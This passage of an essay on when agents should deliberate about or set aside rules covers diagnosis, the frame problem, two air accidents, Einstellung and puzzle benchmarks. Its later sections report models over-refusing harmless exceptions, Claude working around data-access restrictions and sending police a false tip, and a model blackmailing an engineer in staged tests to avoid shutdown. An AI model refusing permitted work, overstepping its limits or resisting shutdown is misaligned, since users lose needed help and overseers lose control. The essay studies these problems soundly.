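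PreAct, which is not among the systems they list, comes close because it stops at a failed check and compiles the full agent's solution. But the full agent works on the live screen, so every action it tries has a real effect, whereas a Soar program can compare both valves in a substate without opening either. This difference matters little when the agent is adding a contact, which the user can delete, but it matters when the agent is trying out ways to send a payment.

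## Why does deliberation only sometimes succeed?

An agent can notice an exception, stop its routine in time and still reach the wrong answer. It may have false or incomplete information, or it may have the right information and not think of it. It may run out of time, or keep returning to a method that used to work. Sometimes the agent would have answered correctly if it had not deliberated.

### Missing and false facts

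Suppose an electrician has mistakenly connected the controller's cable for valve B to valve A. When debris blocks A, someone works out from the five facts that opening B will lower the pressure and sends the command. The command goes to A, so B stays shut and the gas keeps rising by 5 units a minute. Every step of the reasoning was sound, but it assumed that the wiring was correct, and nobody had questioned that.

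Davis, Shrobe and colleagues (1982) ran into this problem with a program that diagnoses digital circuits, described in *Diagnosis Based on Description of Structure and Function*. The program has a description of the circuit's parts and how each should behave. It compares the expected output with the actual output, then works backwards along the wires to find components that could explain the difference. They found that this method could not handle some well-known classes of fault because it contained hidden assumptions about what can go wrong.

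In *Diagnosis via Causal Reasoning*, Davis (1983) works through a fault of this kind in a six-stage circuit that adds two binary numbers. Each stage handles one digit, from the 1s to the 32s.

1. The circuit adds 21 and 19 and gives 36 instead of 40. Since 21 is 16 + 4 + 1, losing the 4 would explain this: 17 + 19 = 36. Three components could cause the error on their own: the wire that carries the 4, the stage that adds the 4s, and the stage before it.
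2. A further test adds 1 and 19 and gives 4 instead of 20. Losing the 16 from 19 would explain this: 1 + 3 = 4. Only the wire that carries the 16 and the stage that adds the 16s could cause this error alone.
3. No component appears on both lists, so no single broken component can explain both results. The program therefore gives up the assumption that the circuit's wiring matches the diagram. It considers a *bridge*, an accidental connection such as a splash of solder between two neighbouring pins.
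4. In this type of circuit, if two wires touch and one carries a 0, both end up carrying a 0. A bridge would explain the results if each wire pulled the other down in one of the tests. Two pairs of points fit this pattern, but their pins are not next to each other on the board.
5. The program looks at the parts inside each stage and finds four more pairs that fit, two of them with neighbouring pins. Two final tests show that the bridge joins the wire carrying the first number's 4 to a wire inside the stage for the 16s.

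Davis devised the tests by hand, and the program did the rest. Bridges are hard to diagnose because the two wires they join are next to each other on the board but far apart in the diagram of what the circuit does. Someone working only from that diagram has no reason to suspect that the wires are joined.

Heat, stray electrical effects and solder can link almost any two components, so a program whose model included every possible connection would treat every component as a possible cause. But if the model leaves out a connection, the program can never diagnose the faults that connection causes. In *Diagnostic Reasoning Based on Structure and Behavior*, Davis (1984) made it the overall strategy for troubleshooting to start with the simplest assumptions and relax them one at a time when they lead to a contradiction. After single broken components and bridges, the program would consider signals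 travelling the wrong way, multiple faults, timing errors, assembly errors and finally design errors.

The strategy works only if the evidence produces a contradiction. After the test with 21 and 19, the program had three satisfactory explanations, and none was a bridge. A technician who stopped there would have replaced a working part. The strategy also requires that somebody has listed the right kind of fault. Hamscher and Davis (1987), in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, observe that most programs of this type have similar built-in assumptions, so consulting several may just repeat the same mistake.

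### Finding the facts that matter

In many scientific problems, somebody has already decided which facts are relevant. Astronomy students, for example, learn from their textbook at the start that a planet's orbit depends on its mass, position and velocity, but not on its shape or chemical composition. McCarthy contrasts this with everyday problems, in which the reasoner does not know which facts are relevant, and an unexpected obstacle may require knowledge that nobody had connected with the task. Astronomers occasionally face the same difficulty. McCarthy mentions a theory that a companion star of the sun periodically sends comets towards the Earth and causes mass extinctions, which would make fossils relevant to the study of orbits.

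Trying every combination of facts is impractical. A program with 1,000 facts has about 166 million ways to choose three of them, and at a million combinations a second it would check them all in under three minutes. With 100,000 facts, still far fewer than an adult knows, it would take more than five years.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the difficulty in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a story about robots. A robot learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out. The robot knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but it has not worked out that moving the wagon will also move the bomb.

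Its designers build another robot that works out the consequences of its actions. This one proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and it is still deriving such consequences when the bomb explodes. They then build one that separates relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, identifying and ignoring thousands of irrelevant consequences, until the bomb goes off. This last robot is caught in the regress of metareasoning, because it uses up its time deciding what to think about.

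Dennett connected the story with the *frame problem*, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had described in a narrower form in 1969. A program that reasons in logic needs statements of what each action leaves unchanged, or it cannot conclude that the tank is still the same colour after a valve opens. With 20 actions and 50 properties, somebody might have to write nearly 1,000 of them. Logicians have since found compact ways to state that a property stays the same unless something changes it. This removes most of the writing, but the program still has to choose which of the many possible conclusions are worth proving.

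Language models are unlikely to waste time on irrelevant facts such as the colour of the walls, because they do not search through a list of separate statements and training makes them good at producing facts related to a question. But like the robot that knew where the bomb was, they can fail to use what they know. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) reports that models repeatedly failed four kinds of clinical reasoning task even when they had the necessary background knowledge. It attributes this to the models' architecture and concludes that making them larger will not be enough to fix it. The failures are good evidence that having a fact and using it are separate abilities, but they do not establish the cause. The models of 2025 could also share this weakness because of how developers trained them.

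### Two flights

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, so two copilots were at the controls. Within about ten seconds, one of them said they had lost the speed readings.

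The crew had therefore noticed the exception, and the procedure for it was to hold a set nose angle and engine thrust until they could sort out the readings. Neither copilot called for this procedure. The one flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed from 35,000 feet to nearly 38,000. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to support the aircraft, and the pilot has to lower the nose.

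The pilot flying mostly kept the nose up, and at one point said that they seemed to be going extremely fast. The stall warning may have encouraged this. It cut out when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers treated such readings as invalid. When the nose dropped, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct action could set off the alarm. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never formally identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

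On 4 November 2010, a turbine disc burst in one of the four engines of Qantas flight 32, four minutes after it left Singapore for Sydney. Fragments cut through the wing and damaged the fuel, hydraulic and electrical systems. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation, the crew at first knew only that there had been two loud bangs and that the cockpit display was filling with warnings. The captain levelled off, and the crew found that they could still control the aircraft. They circled near Singapore for about 50 minutes while they worked through the procedures on the display.

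The crew also looked for facts that the display did not give them. One of the five pilots went into the cabin and saw the damage to the wing and the leaking fuel. When the display called for fuel transfers between tanks, the crew decided against further transfers because they did not trust the damaged pipes. Their first calculation of the landing distance gave no answer, so they corrected the inputs and found that the aircraft could stop with about 100 metres of runway left. They tested how the aircraft handled at low speed before they committed to landing. It stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway, and none of the 469 people on board was hurt.

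These two cases cannot show that one crew reasoned better than the other. The Qantas crew had more than an hour and a half, five pilots, daylight and an aircraft that the autopilot could still fly. The Air France copilots had less than a minute before the aircraft left the conditions in which it could fly safely. BEA also found that neither copilot had practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude.

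The comparison does show how much deliberation depended on a holding action. Circling gave the Qantas crew time to inspect the wing, question the display and repeat a calculation. Keeping to the fixed nose angle and thrust would have given the Air France crew time as well, and it required no diagnosis. A simulator study by Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams (2013) provides better evidence that surprise itself impairs pilots. They gave 18 airline pilots familiar emergencies, including a stall. The pilots followed their training closely when an emergency was presented as they had practised it, but responded less consistently when it came unexpectedly.

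### Persisting with a method that used to work

A person with plenty of time may still fail because a familiar method gets in the way. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people measured out a given amount of water using three jars, A, B and C. In the training problems, the solution was always to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice. Later problems had a shorter solution, and the practised method did not work on one of them.

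| Problem | A | B | C | Amount needed | Result of B − A − 2C | Shorter solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | None |
| Training | 14 | 163 | 25 | 99 | 99 | None |
| Two solutions | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C |
| Two solutions | 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | 18 | A + C |
| Practised method fails | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C |

In a widely quoted set of results, about 83% of people who had done the training used the long method on the first problems that had a shorter solution, compared with fewer than 1% of those who had skipped it. The long method is inefficient on these problems but not wrong, and anyone with a reliable method may sensibly stop looking for another.

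Failure on the last problem in the table is harder to excuse. The practised method gives 42 instead of 25, so anyone who checks the arithmetic can see that it doesn't work. The solution takes a single subtraction, yet about 64% of the trained people did not find it, compared with about 5% of the others. Reason's model, in which people try familiar rules before they reason, would explain a delay but not these failures. Luchins called the effect *Einstellung*, German for a mental set. When he had people write "Don't be blind" on their papers after the training, more than half of them found the shorter solutions.

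Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet (2008) found a likely reason why deliberation sometimes fails by tracking the eyes of strong chess players. The players looked at a position that contained a well-known winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. After finding the well-known sequence, they said they were searching for something better, but their first idea still directed where they looked, and their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for that solution.

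Researchers have run similar tests on language models by altering familiar problems. Suppose a case description matches a heart attack in every detail except one, which rules it out. A model that relies on the overall resemblance will still answer "heart attack". Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote mARC-QA, a set of medical questions based on this principle, and gave it to physicians and to leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o1. The physicians did considerably better, and the models were often confident in their wrong answers. *MedEinst* (2026) paired ordinary cases with altered versions. Frontier models diagnosed the ordinary cases accurately but were highly susceptible to the familiar wrong answer on the altered ones, so ignorance of the disease was not the problem. *MedEinst* leaves open how strong the effect is in rare diseases and in patients with several conditions.

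*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, provides evidence from outside medicine. It describes a collection of puzzle games. A player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has a few keys to press or squares to click. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player should have learned in earlier ones.

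ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026, examined 160 recordings of the two models playing games. The models' most common failure was noticing what a key did without working out what it was for. In a game about painting, Claude Opus 4.7 learned within six moves that one key rotated a container and another poured the paint, but it never used the two together to copy the target picture. The models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong, and wasted moves testing rules from those games.

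Another failure closely resembles the water jars, because success strengthened a wrong explanation. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves using the false theory that clicking teleported its character. The level was easy enough for the mistake not to matter. The next level required pushing objects of the right shape into place, but the model kept this theory and never recovered. In another game, it discovered a new rule at move 227 and then began relying on imaginary rules about punching holes.

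GPT-5.5 often had the opposite problem. It described the correct idea but kept proposing alternatives and committed to none of them. Telling a model to be more open-minded would help with the first failure but worsen this one. ARC Prize used coding agents to analyse the recordings and had a person check the findings. It does not report how often each failure occurred, so the analysis is better evidence of the kinds of mistake than of their frequency.

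Some of the apparent fixation may have been forgetting. An agent that cannot remember why it rejected a theory is likely to adopt it again, and in a recording this looks the same as fixation. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of the painting game once it could keep its earlier reasoning between moves and compress that reasoning when it grew too long. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. The Decoder gives GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score with these settings as 38.3%.

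### When reasoning makes the answer worse

People are sometimes worse at a task when they think about it in words. In experiments that the psychologist Jonathan Schooler began in the 1980s, people who described a face they had seen were less able to recognise it afterwards. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether step-by-step reasoning also harms language models on several tasks of this type. In one task, models had to judge whether strings of letters followed a hidden pattern. On this task, OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, was up to 36.3 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4o answering directly.

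In another of their tasks, GPT-4o had to learn which of two groups each vehicle in a list belonged to. One feature predicted the group for most vehicles, with some exceptions, and the licence plate identified each vehicle individually. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list to get every vehicle right when it answered directly, and 12.5 when it reasoned first. When reasoning, it kept trying to explain the groups with a general rule, even after feedback that the rule was wrong for some vehicles, when it only had to remember which ones. Trying to explain such categories can slow people down in the same way.

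Reasoning did not harm the models on every task that is difficult for people to think about. Some of these tasks are difficult for people because of limits that a model does not share, such as a small working memory. These results are two years old and the models are long out of date, but the effect has not disappeared. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) tested 95 models on real clinical text and found that reasoning step by step often reduced performance. It attributes this mainly to errors that accumulated in longer chains and to reasoning that was not well grounded in clinical concepts. Abbreviations and numbers caused particular trouble. The study did not test remedies such as taking a majority vote over several answers.

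Errors can accumulate over a chain of reasoning. If each step is right 98% of the time and the model never corrects itself, a chain of 10 steps is entirely right about 82% of the time and a chain of 50 steps about 36%. Under these assumptions, if the model's immediate answer would be right 70% of the time, reasoning for up to 17 steps improves its accuracy, and reasoning for longer reduces it. A model that checks its work can do much better because it can correct a mistake before reaching its answer. Checking is easy when the model can compare a result with something outside the chain, such as a program's output or a gauge reading, and difficult when it can only reread the same patient note.

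Reasoning can also make some answers worse even when it improves the average. In He and Feng's mathematics experiment, the slower model changed some right answers to wrong ones but corrected more wrong ones. Neither this result nor Kraishan's finding that reasoning models objected to fewer faults means that deliberation is generally harmful. An agent facing an exception usually has no good immediate answer to spoil, so it has more to gain from thinking than an agent facing a familiar question.

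### Success in unfamiliar games

The same puzzle games that exposed so many failures in the spring of 2026 became evidence of how well machines can deliberate. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark scores a player by the number of moves it needs, compared with people who have never played the game before. If a typical successful person needs *h* moves to finish a level and the model needs *a*, then

level score = (*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>,

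with a limit on how much credit a model can get for beating people. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, they have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. A model that finishes every level in twice as many moves as a person scores 25%. One that matches people on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 3/15, or 20%.

The scoring makes very low scores hard to interpret. The test stops a model once it has used five times as many moves as a human, so the slowest possible success on a level scores 4%. A model that finished only the first level of each game, just before the cutoff, would score about 0.27% overall. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the launch in March 2026, scored 0.50%, so it performed very badly but may have finished some levels. Although the human score is 100%, a typical person would not have solved every game, because ten people tried each one and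 the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished it.

Scores rose within months. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in early July, Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% two weeks later, and GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also scored above 97% in November. Many smaller models released that autumn still scored below 10%.

The 100% score came from GPT-6.2 Astra in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September, explains that a model in the standard setup carries forward only the notes it writes, while the adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories.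 Neither setup includes instructions on how to play.

| Reasoning effort of GPT-6 Astra | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Preserving reasoning between moves made a larger difference than increasing effort. In the standard setup, which discards hidden reasoning after every move, a little reasoning was worse than none. This may be because a model with no hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible notes, which it keeps, but ARC Prize does not test this explanation. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra did almost equally well at every level of effort.

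The model also learned from fewer attempts than people did. At maximum effort in the adapted setup, it needed fewer moves than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected such efficiency to remain a human advantage. The model's notes recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact notation it had invented for each game. In a separate test where it could write programs, it built tools for a maze with moving guards, including a monitor that compared the model's predictions with what happened on the screen.

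This is strong evidence against the view that machines can deliberate only about situations close to their training. GPT-6 Astra formed a theory of an unfamiliar world, tested it and revised it, which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had failed to do a few months earlier. But the games remove several of the difficulties in this section, all of which the Air France crew faced. Nothing moves while the model is thinking, the rules are fixed and never depend on chance, every game has a definite solution, and a wrong move rarely does lasting harm.

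The games also give the model no reason to rely on a routine. A player who starts a game without instructions knows that it has to be worked out, whereas a silent exception such as the blocked valve comes without warning. Later levels do introduce new rules, which is how Opus 4.7's false theory failed, but a new level is itself a sign that something may have changed. A closer test would let a model master one game and then change what one of the keys does in the middle of a level, with nothing on the screen to mark the change.

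## Should a machine's reasoning be allowed to set its rules aside?

Even if a machine reasons well about an unfamiliar situation, it may not be entitled to act on its conclusion. When debris blocks valve A, the tank's controller should set aside its rule, because the engineer wrote "if the pressure is high, open A" only as a quick way to keep the pressure down. Suppose the controller must also never open valve B while a maintenance crew has marked it as locked, because the crew sometimes works inside the waste pipe behind it. One evening, B is still marked as locked two hours after the shift ended, and nothing has moved near the pipe in that time. The controller concludes that the crew went home and forgot about the lock.

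The controller is probably right that the pipe is empty. But if it opens B every time it reaches that conclusion, it will eventually do so with somebody inside, and the lock is there to protect the crew from that mistake.

The rule about A is a *shortcut*, a stored way of getting a result, so the agent has no reason to follow it when it stops producing that result. The lock is a *binding rule*, which its author means to apply even when the agent disagrees. The wording often doesn't show which kind a rule is. If a friend says "Don't spend more than $10", the $10 could be a rough idea of a fair price or all the money the friend has left.

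### Aristotle on equity

Aristotle made the classic case for exceptions in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argued that laws have to be general, but human affairs vary too much for a general statement to be right every time, so lawmakers knowingly write for the usual case. *Equity* corrects the law where its generality leads to a wrong result, and whoever applies equity should decide as the lawmaker would have if present. Aristotle compared equity to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

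General rules sometimes go wrong, as Aristotle said, and the qualification problem gives a modern reason why. But he also assumed that somebody can recognise such a case and work out what the lawmaker would have wanted. It is much less certain that a program can do this, or a person with three minutes to act.

Equity is also stricter than it may seem, because the standard is the lawmaker's view, not the agent's. The engineer who introduced the locks would surely not let the controller ignore one just because the shift was over, so equity in Aristotle's sense would require the controller to keep valve B shut.

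### Why follow a rule one disagrees with?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained how a rule can bind somebody who disagrees with it. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he describes Ann, who has to decide tonight about a complicated investment. She is exhausted and doesn't trust her judgement, so she turns the offer down without working out whether it is a good one. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her own assessment, though it isn't evidence against the investment. Raz calls this an *exclusionary reason*, and argues that orders and promises also give people such reasons.

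Raz later argued, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), that an authority is normally legitimate if people would do better by following its instructions than by relying on their own judgement. Whether they would do better depends on the subject. The tank's controller has better information than the engineer about tonight's pressure but much worse information than the crew about who is in the pipe, so it could reasonably have discretion over A but not over a locked B.

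An agent that never examines its instructions may follow absurd ones. Raz distinguished how clear a mistake is from how large it is. If someone adds thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, the sum is clearly wrong, though perhaps not by much. A sum that is off by thousands may look fine until somebody repeats the addition. An agent could therefore reject clearly mistaken instructions without reconsidering the rest. This would help with an order to open a valve that doesn't exist, but not with most silent exceptions, which can do great harm and still look normal.

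Frederick Schauer, another legal philosopher, discusses a restaurant that bans dogs because they tend to annoy the customers. The ban keeps out a dog that would have slept under the table, and it does nothing about a customer who shouts. If the staff admitted every dog they thought was quiet, they would be applying the reason for the rule instead of the rule. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Schauer accepts that rules therefore give worse results than perfect judgement would. He defends them partly because decision-makers are fallible and partly because rules let other people predict what will be decided.

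The argument from fallibility depends on how often the agent makes each kind of mistake. Suppose a rule gives a bad result in 20 of 1,000 cases. An agent with discretion recognises 16 of the 20, but it also makes an unwarranted exception in 3% of the other 980, or about 29 cases. It then makes about 33 mistakes, compared with 20 if it always follows the rule. Discretion would reduce mistakes only if the agent made unwarranted exceptions in fewer than about 1.6% of ordinary cases. If each unwarranted exception did ten times as much harm as a missed one, the rate would have to be below about 0.16% for discretion to reduce total harm.

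Predictability also has drawbacks. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a study of language models acting as judges, gives a legal example. Kansas limits the damages that accident victims can claim, and Nebraska does not. A Wyoming court hearing a lawsuit over a car accident in either state must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts use a looser standard that emphasises whether the parties live in the same state. Lawyers can predict the Wyoming court's choice more easily, but the court will apply the Kansas limit even to two Nebraskans who happened to collide in Kansas.

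Predictability matters only if somebody relies on it. The crew in the waste pipe is relying on the lock, but nobody makes plans that depend on a friend refusing to pay a cent too much for flour.

### Flour for a cent too much

In 2022, Zhijing Jin, Sydney Levine and colleagues published MoralExceptQA, which tests whether language models can predict when people find it acceptable to break a rule, such as the rule against cutting in line. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) reports that the models of that time did little better than chance, and often predicted that people would always allow an exception or never allow one.

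In a study first released in March 2025, DiSorbo and colleagues asked models to make the decision themselves. They wrote ten scenarios, each with a policy and six versions of a case that breaks it. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has said not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the version. They gave the scenarios to 13 models and 303 people in the United States. Each person answered one randomly chosen version of every scenario, so about 50 people answered each version.

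When the flour cost $10.01, 92.3% of people bought it. When a customer wanted to return a shirt that had arrived torn, 72.7% accepted the return, even though the policy required returned shirts to be in their original condition. People distinguished between small and large violations. Most (59.6%) approved a pizza delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted area, but 90.6% refused one 15 miles outside it.

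The models refused nearly every request, often regardless of how small the violation was. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 versions. Claude models did so in 58, Llama models in 55 and Gemini models in 48. One model refused to take back the torn shirt because the shirt was not in its original condition.

The researchers also tried to make the models more flexible. When told to reason from consequences, duties or virtues, the models mostly gave new justifications for refusing. GPT-4o, asked to consider only consequences, declined to buy the $10.01 flour because the friend might be upset. The table shows the results of the other methods, measured by the average difference, in percentage points, between a model's refusal rate and people's.

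| Model and method | Before | After | After, on other scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning step by step | 45.3 | 40.6 | – |
| GPT-4o, trained on people's yes-or-no answers | 42.6 | 29.3 | – |
| GPT-4o, trained on answers with explanations | 42.6 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, trained on yes-or-no answers | 37.4 | 16.2 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, trained on answers with explanations | 37.4 | 21.9 | 15.8 |

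Explanations made a large difference for GPT-4o, even though it received only 50 of them per scenario, compared with 303 yes-or-no answers. However, the GPT-4o figures come from only four or five scenarios, because OpenAI's system rejected the training data for the rest. For Gemini, explanations worked slightly less well than yes-or-no answers. Both models applied some of what they had learned to scenarios they had not trained on. Their refusals also matched people's better across the different sizes of violation, so they had not simply become more lenient.

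These results do not show that the people were right. The scenarios include both shortcuts and rules that may be binding. The limit on flour is probably a shortcut. But 79.1% of people also gave immediate food stamps to a family with an income one dollar above the legal limit, and a real welfare officer may have no authority to do that. DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals may be stricter than the public, and that this may be preferable where an exception has legal or wider consequences. The experiment also required a yes or a no, so participants could not call the friend about the flour before deciding.

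A role sometimes requires strictness. In *Judge AI* (2026), GPT-4o decided a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 human judges. Sympathy seemed to influence the human judges, although they avoided mentioning it. GPT-4o followed the law more closely than the judges did, as law students had, and *Silicon Formalism* reports the same of other leading models. People who want judges to ignore sympathy might prefer the models' decisions.

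How strict models are depends on the setting, however. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tested models that check whether a response breaks a rule. Depending on the model, verdicts differed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules when the model received the full set instead of one rule alone, and nearly all the changes were towards leniency. Many of the largest changes involved style rules, such as being concise. DiSorbo's scenarios presented one policy at a time, so they may overstate how strict a model would be with a long company manual.

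### Working around restrictions

In October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported the opposite failure. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended, including getting round restrictions on data access. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic classed most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

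Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than security incidents it had reported earlier. The report describes selected cases, so it cannot show how often such behaviour occurs, but it is clear evidence that models do not always treat a restriction as binding.

One of the cases was a different kind of failure. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The tip went to spam, and Anthropic did not discover it for more than two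 months.

The model arguably followed its list of prohibitions, but the list was incomplete, as McCarthy would have expected. Reasoning about the list's purpose would have made the model more cautious, since a false murder tip is worse than some of the actions the list prohibited. So a designer could let a machine use its own judgement to extend a prohibition but not to relax one. The drawback is that the machine would refuse unnecessarily more often, and DiSorbo's models already produced many unnecessary refusals.

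Models followed rules strictly in one setting and loosely in another. The studies used different models, but the situations also differed. A model deciding about flour is given a rule and has nothing to gain by making an exception, while an agent in the middle of a task has a goal that the restriction keeps it from reaching. Teaching models to make more exceptions could help in the first situation and do harm in the second.

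### Teaching reasons or teaching cases

If a model understood why a rule exists, it might handle both situations better. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested a related idea at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They used staged dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in 22% of these tests.

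Training the model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. Training it on newly generated examples in which it also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%. Training on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave advice achieved the same result with one twenty-eighth as much data. The model trained on these conversations also did best in a broader audit, even though the conversations looked much less like the tests.

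Training a model on cases alone can hide misbehavior from tests that resemble those cases. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to its blackmail tests, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in those tests. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those dilemmas.

The researchers also had a model rewrite each answer in the advice data to fit Claude's constitution, a document describing how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why. Without this step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19% instead of 1%, even though the answers still gave advice about ethical dilemmas. The quality of the reasons evidently matters a great deal. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that they do not fully understand why some of the methods work.

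The reasons in this training mostly favoured restraint. The most effective instruction for generating examples told the model to object openly to unjust rules while "ultimately defaulting to humans to make the final decision". The experiment therefore provides good evidence that reasons help a model keep to its principles in new situations, but little evidence that they help it recognise when to make an exception. In DiSorbo's study, which tested this more directly, the benefit of explanations depended on the model.

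Anthropic has moved from rules towards reasons. According to Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), an earlier constitution focused on explicit principles and guardrails rather than on judging each situation. The newer one, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, still lists first the aim that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight "during the current phase of development". That qualification fits Raz's condition for authority. If people could establish that a model's judgement on some subject was more reliable than theirs, the argument for the model deferring to them on that subject would be weaker.

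### When the rules cannot all be kept

Even an agent that tries to follow every rule may be unable to. Suppose debris blocks valve A, the crew has locked valve B, and the pressure is rising. The controller must keep the pressure below the limit and must not open B, but with A blocked it can't do both.

In *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, Jones, Wray and Laird (2025) set out what an agent needs to know to deal with such conflicts. They note that designers can often remove direct contradictions between rules in advance, but cannot foresee every conflict that arises from circumstances. In their outline, the agent recognises that the conflict is new before it acts, identifies its type, looks for relevant information, chooses a course of action and checks whether it worked.

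Jones and colleagues use examples involving a program that commands an uncrewed naval ship. In one simulation, the ship has urgent orders to return to port when it receives a report that a sailor fell overboard several miles back. It has only enough fuel for a limited search. A program that simply weighs the value of a rescue against the value of getting back will sometimes leave a sailor it has already spotted, which most people would find unacceptable. Jones and colleagues added a duty to complete the rescue once the sailor is in sight. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the program with this duty did nearly as well as the best program that only weighed the two values. A binding rule can therefore sometimes prevent a terrible decision with little effect on overall results.

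Other examples involve pirates, and together they give seven kinds of knowledge that an agent may need.

| What the agent needs to know | Example |
|---|---|
| Which rules apply, and whether to treat them as duties or as values to weigh | With four ships under attack and time to save one, the duty to protect each becomes a comparison of expected losses |
| How people's preferences depend on details | Rescue becomes a duty once the sailor is in sight |
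| What its equipment can do outside its usual role | A drone for tracking lifeboats can also mark a drifting object |
| What has changed recently | Smaller merchant ships now carry water cannons and can defend themselves |
| How reliable its information is | A memo from command deserves more trust than a social media post |
| What kind of conflict it faces | The pirates and the drifting object both demand the ship's time |
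| Whether a method can settle the conflict | Ranking duties doesn't help when all four are the same duty |

The drone example shows that a conflict between rules may disappear if the agent finds another action. The drone marks the drifting object, and the ship goes after the pirates at once. Similarly, the tank's controller might be able to shut off the gas supply, which would stop the pressure from rising without opening B. An agent that considered only which rule to break would miss these alternatives.

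The list of seven kinds of knowledge is an analysis of the problem, not a tested design. Jones and colleagues did not ask people what they would do in these situations, and they do not claim that the seven are enough for every conflict. They also found no existing system that had all seven.

### Free to reason, but not to act

A compromise is to let an agent reason freely about a binding rule's purpose, but allow it only to stop or ask if it disagrees with the rule. The controller could work out why the lock exists, conclude that it is unnecessary tonight and report this to an operator, but it would have to keep B shut.

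With the earlier numbers, the agent would consult the operator in about 45 of 1,000 cases, 16 of them real exceptions. If the operator always answered correctly, the only errors would be the four exceptions the agent missed, compared with 20 errors under the strict rule and about 33 if the agent acted on its own judgement. But if the operator approved every request without checking, there would again be about 33 errors. The operator may also rely on the agent's description of the situation, and would then make the same mistake as the agent if that description was wrong.

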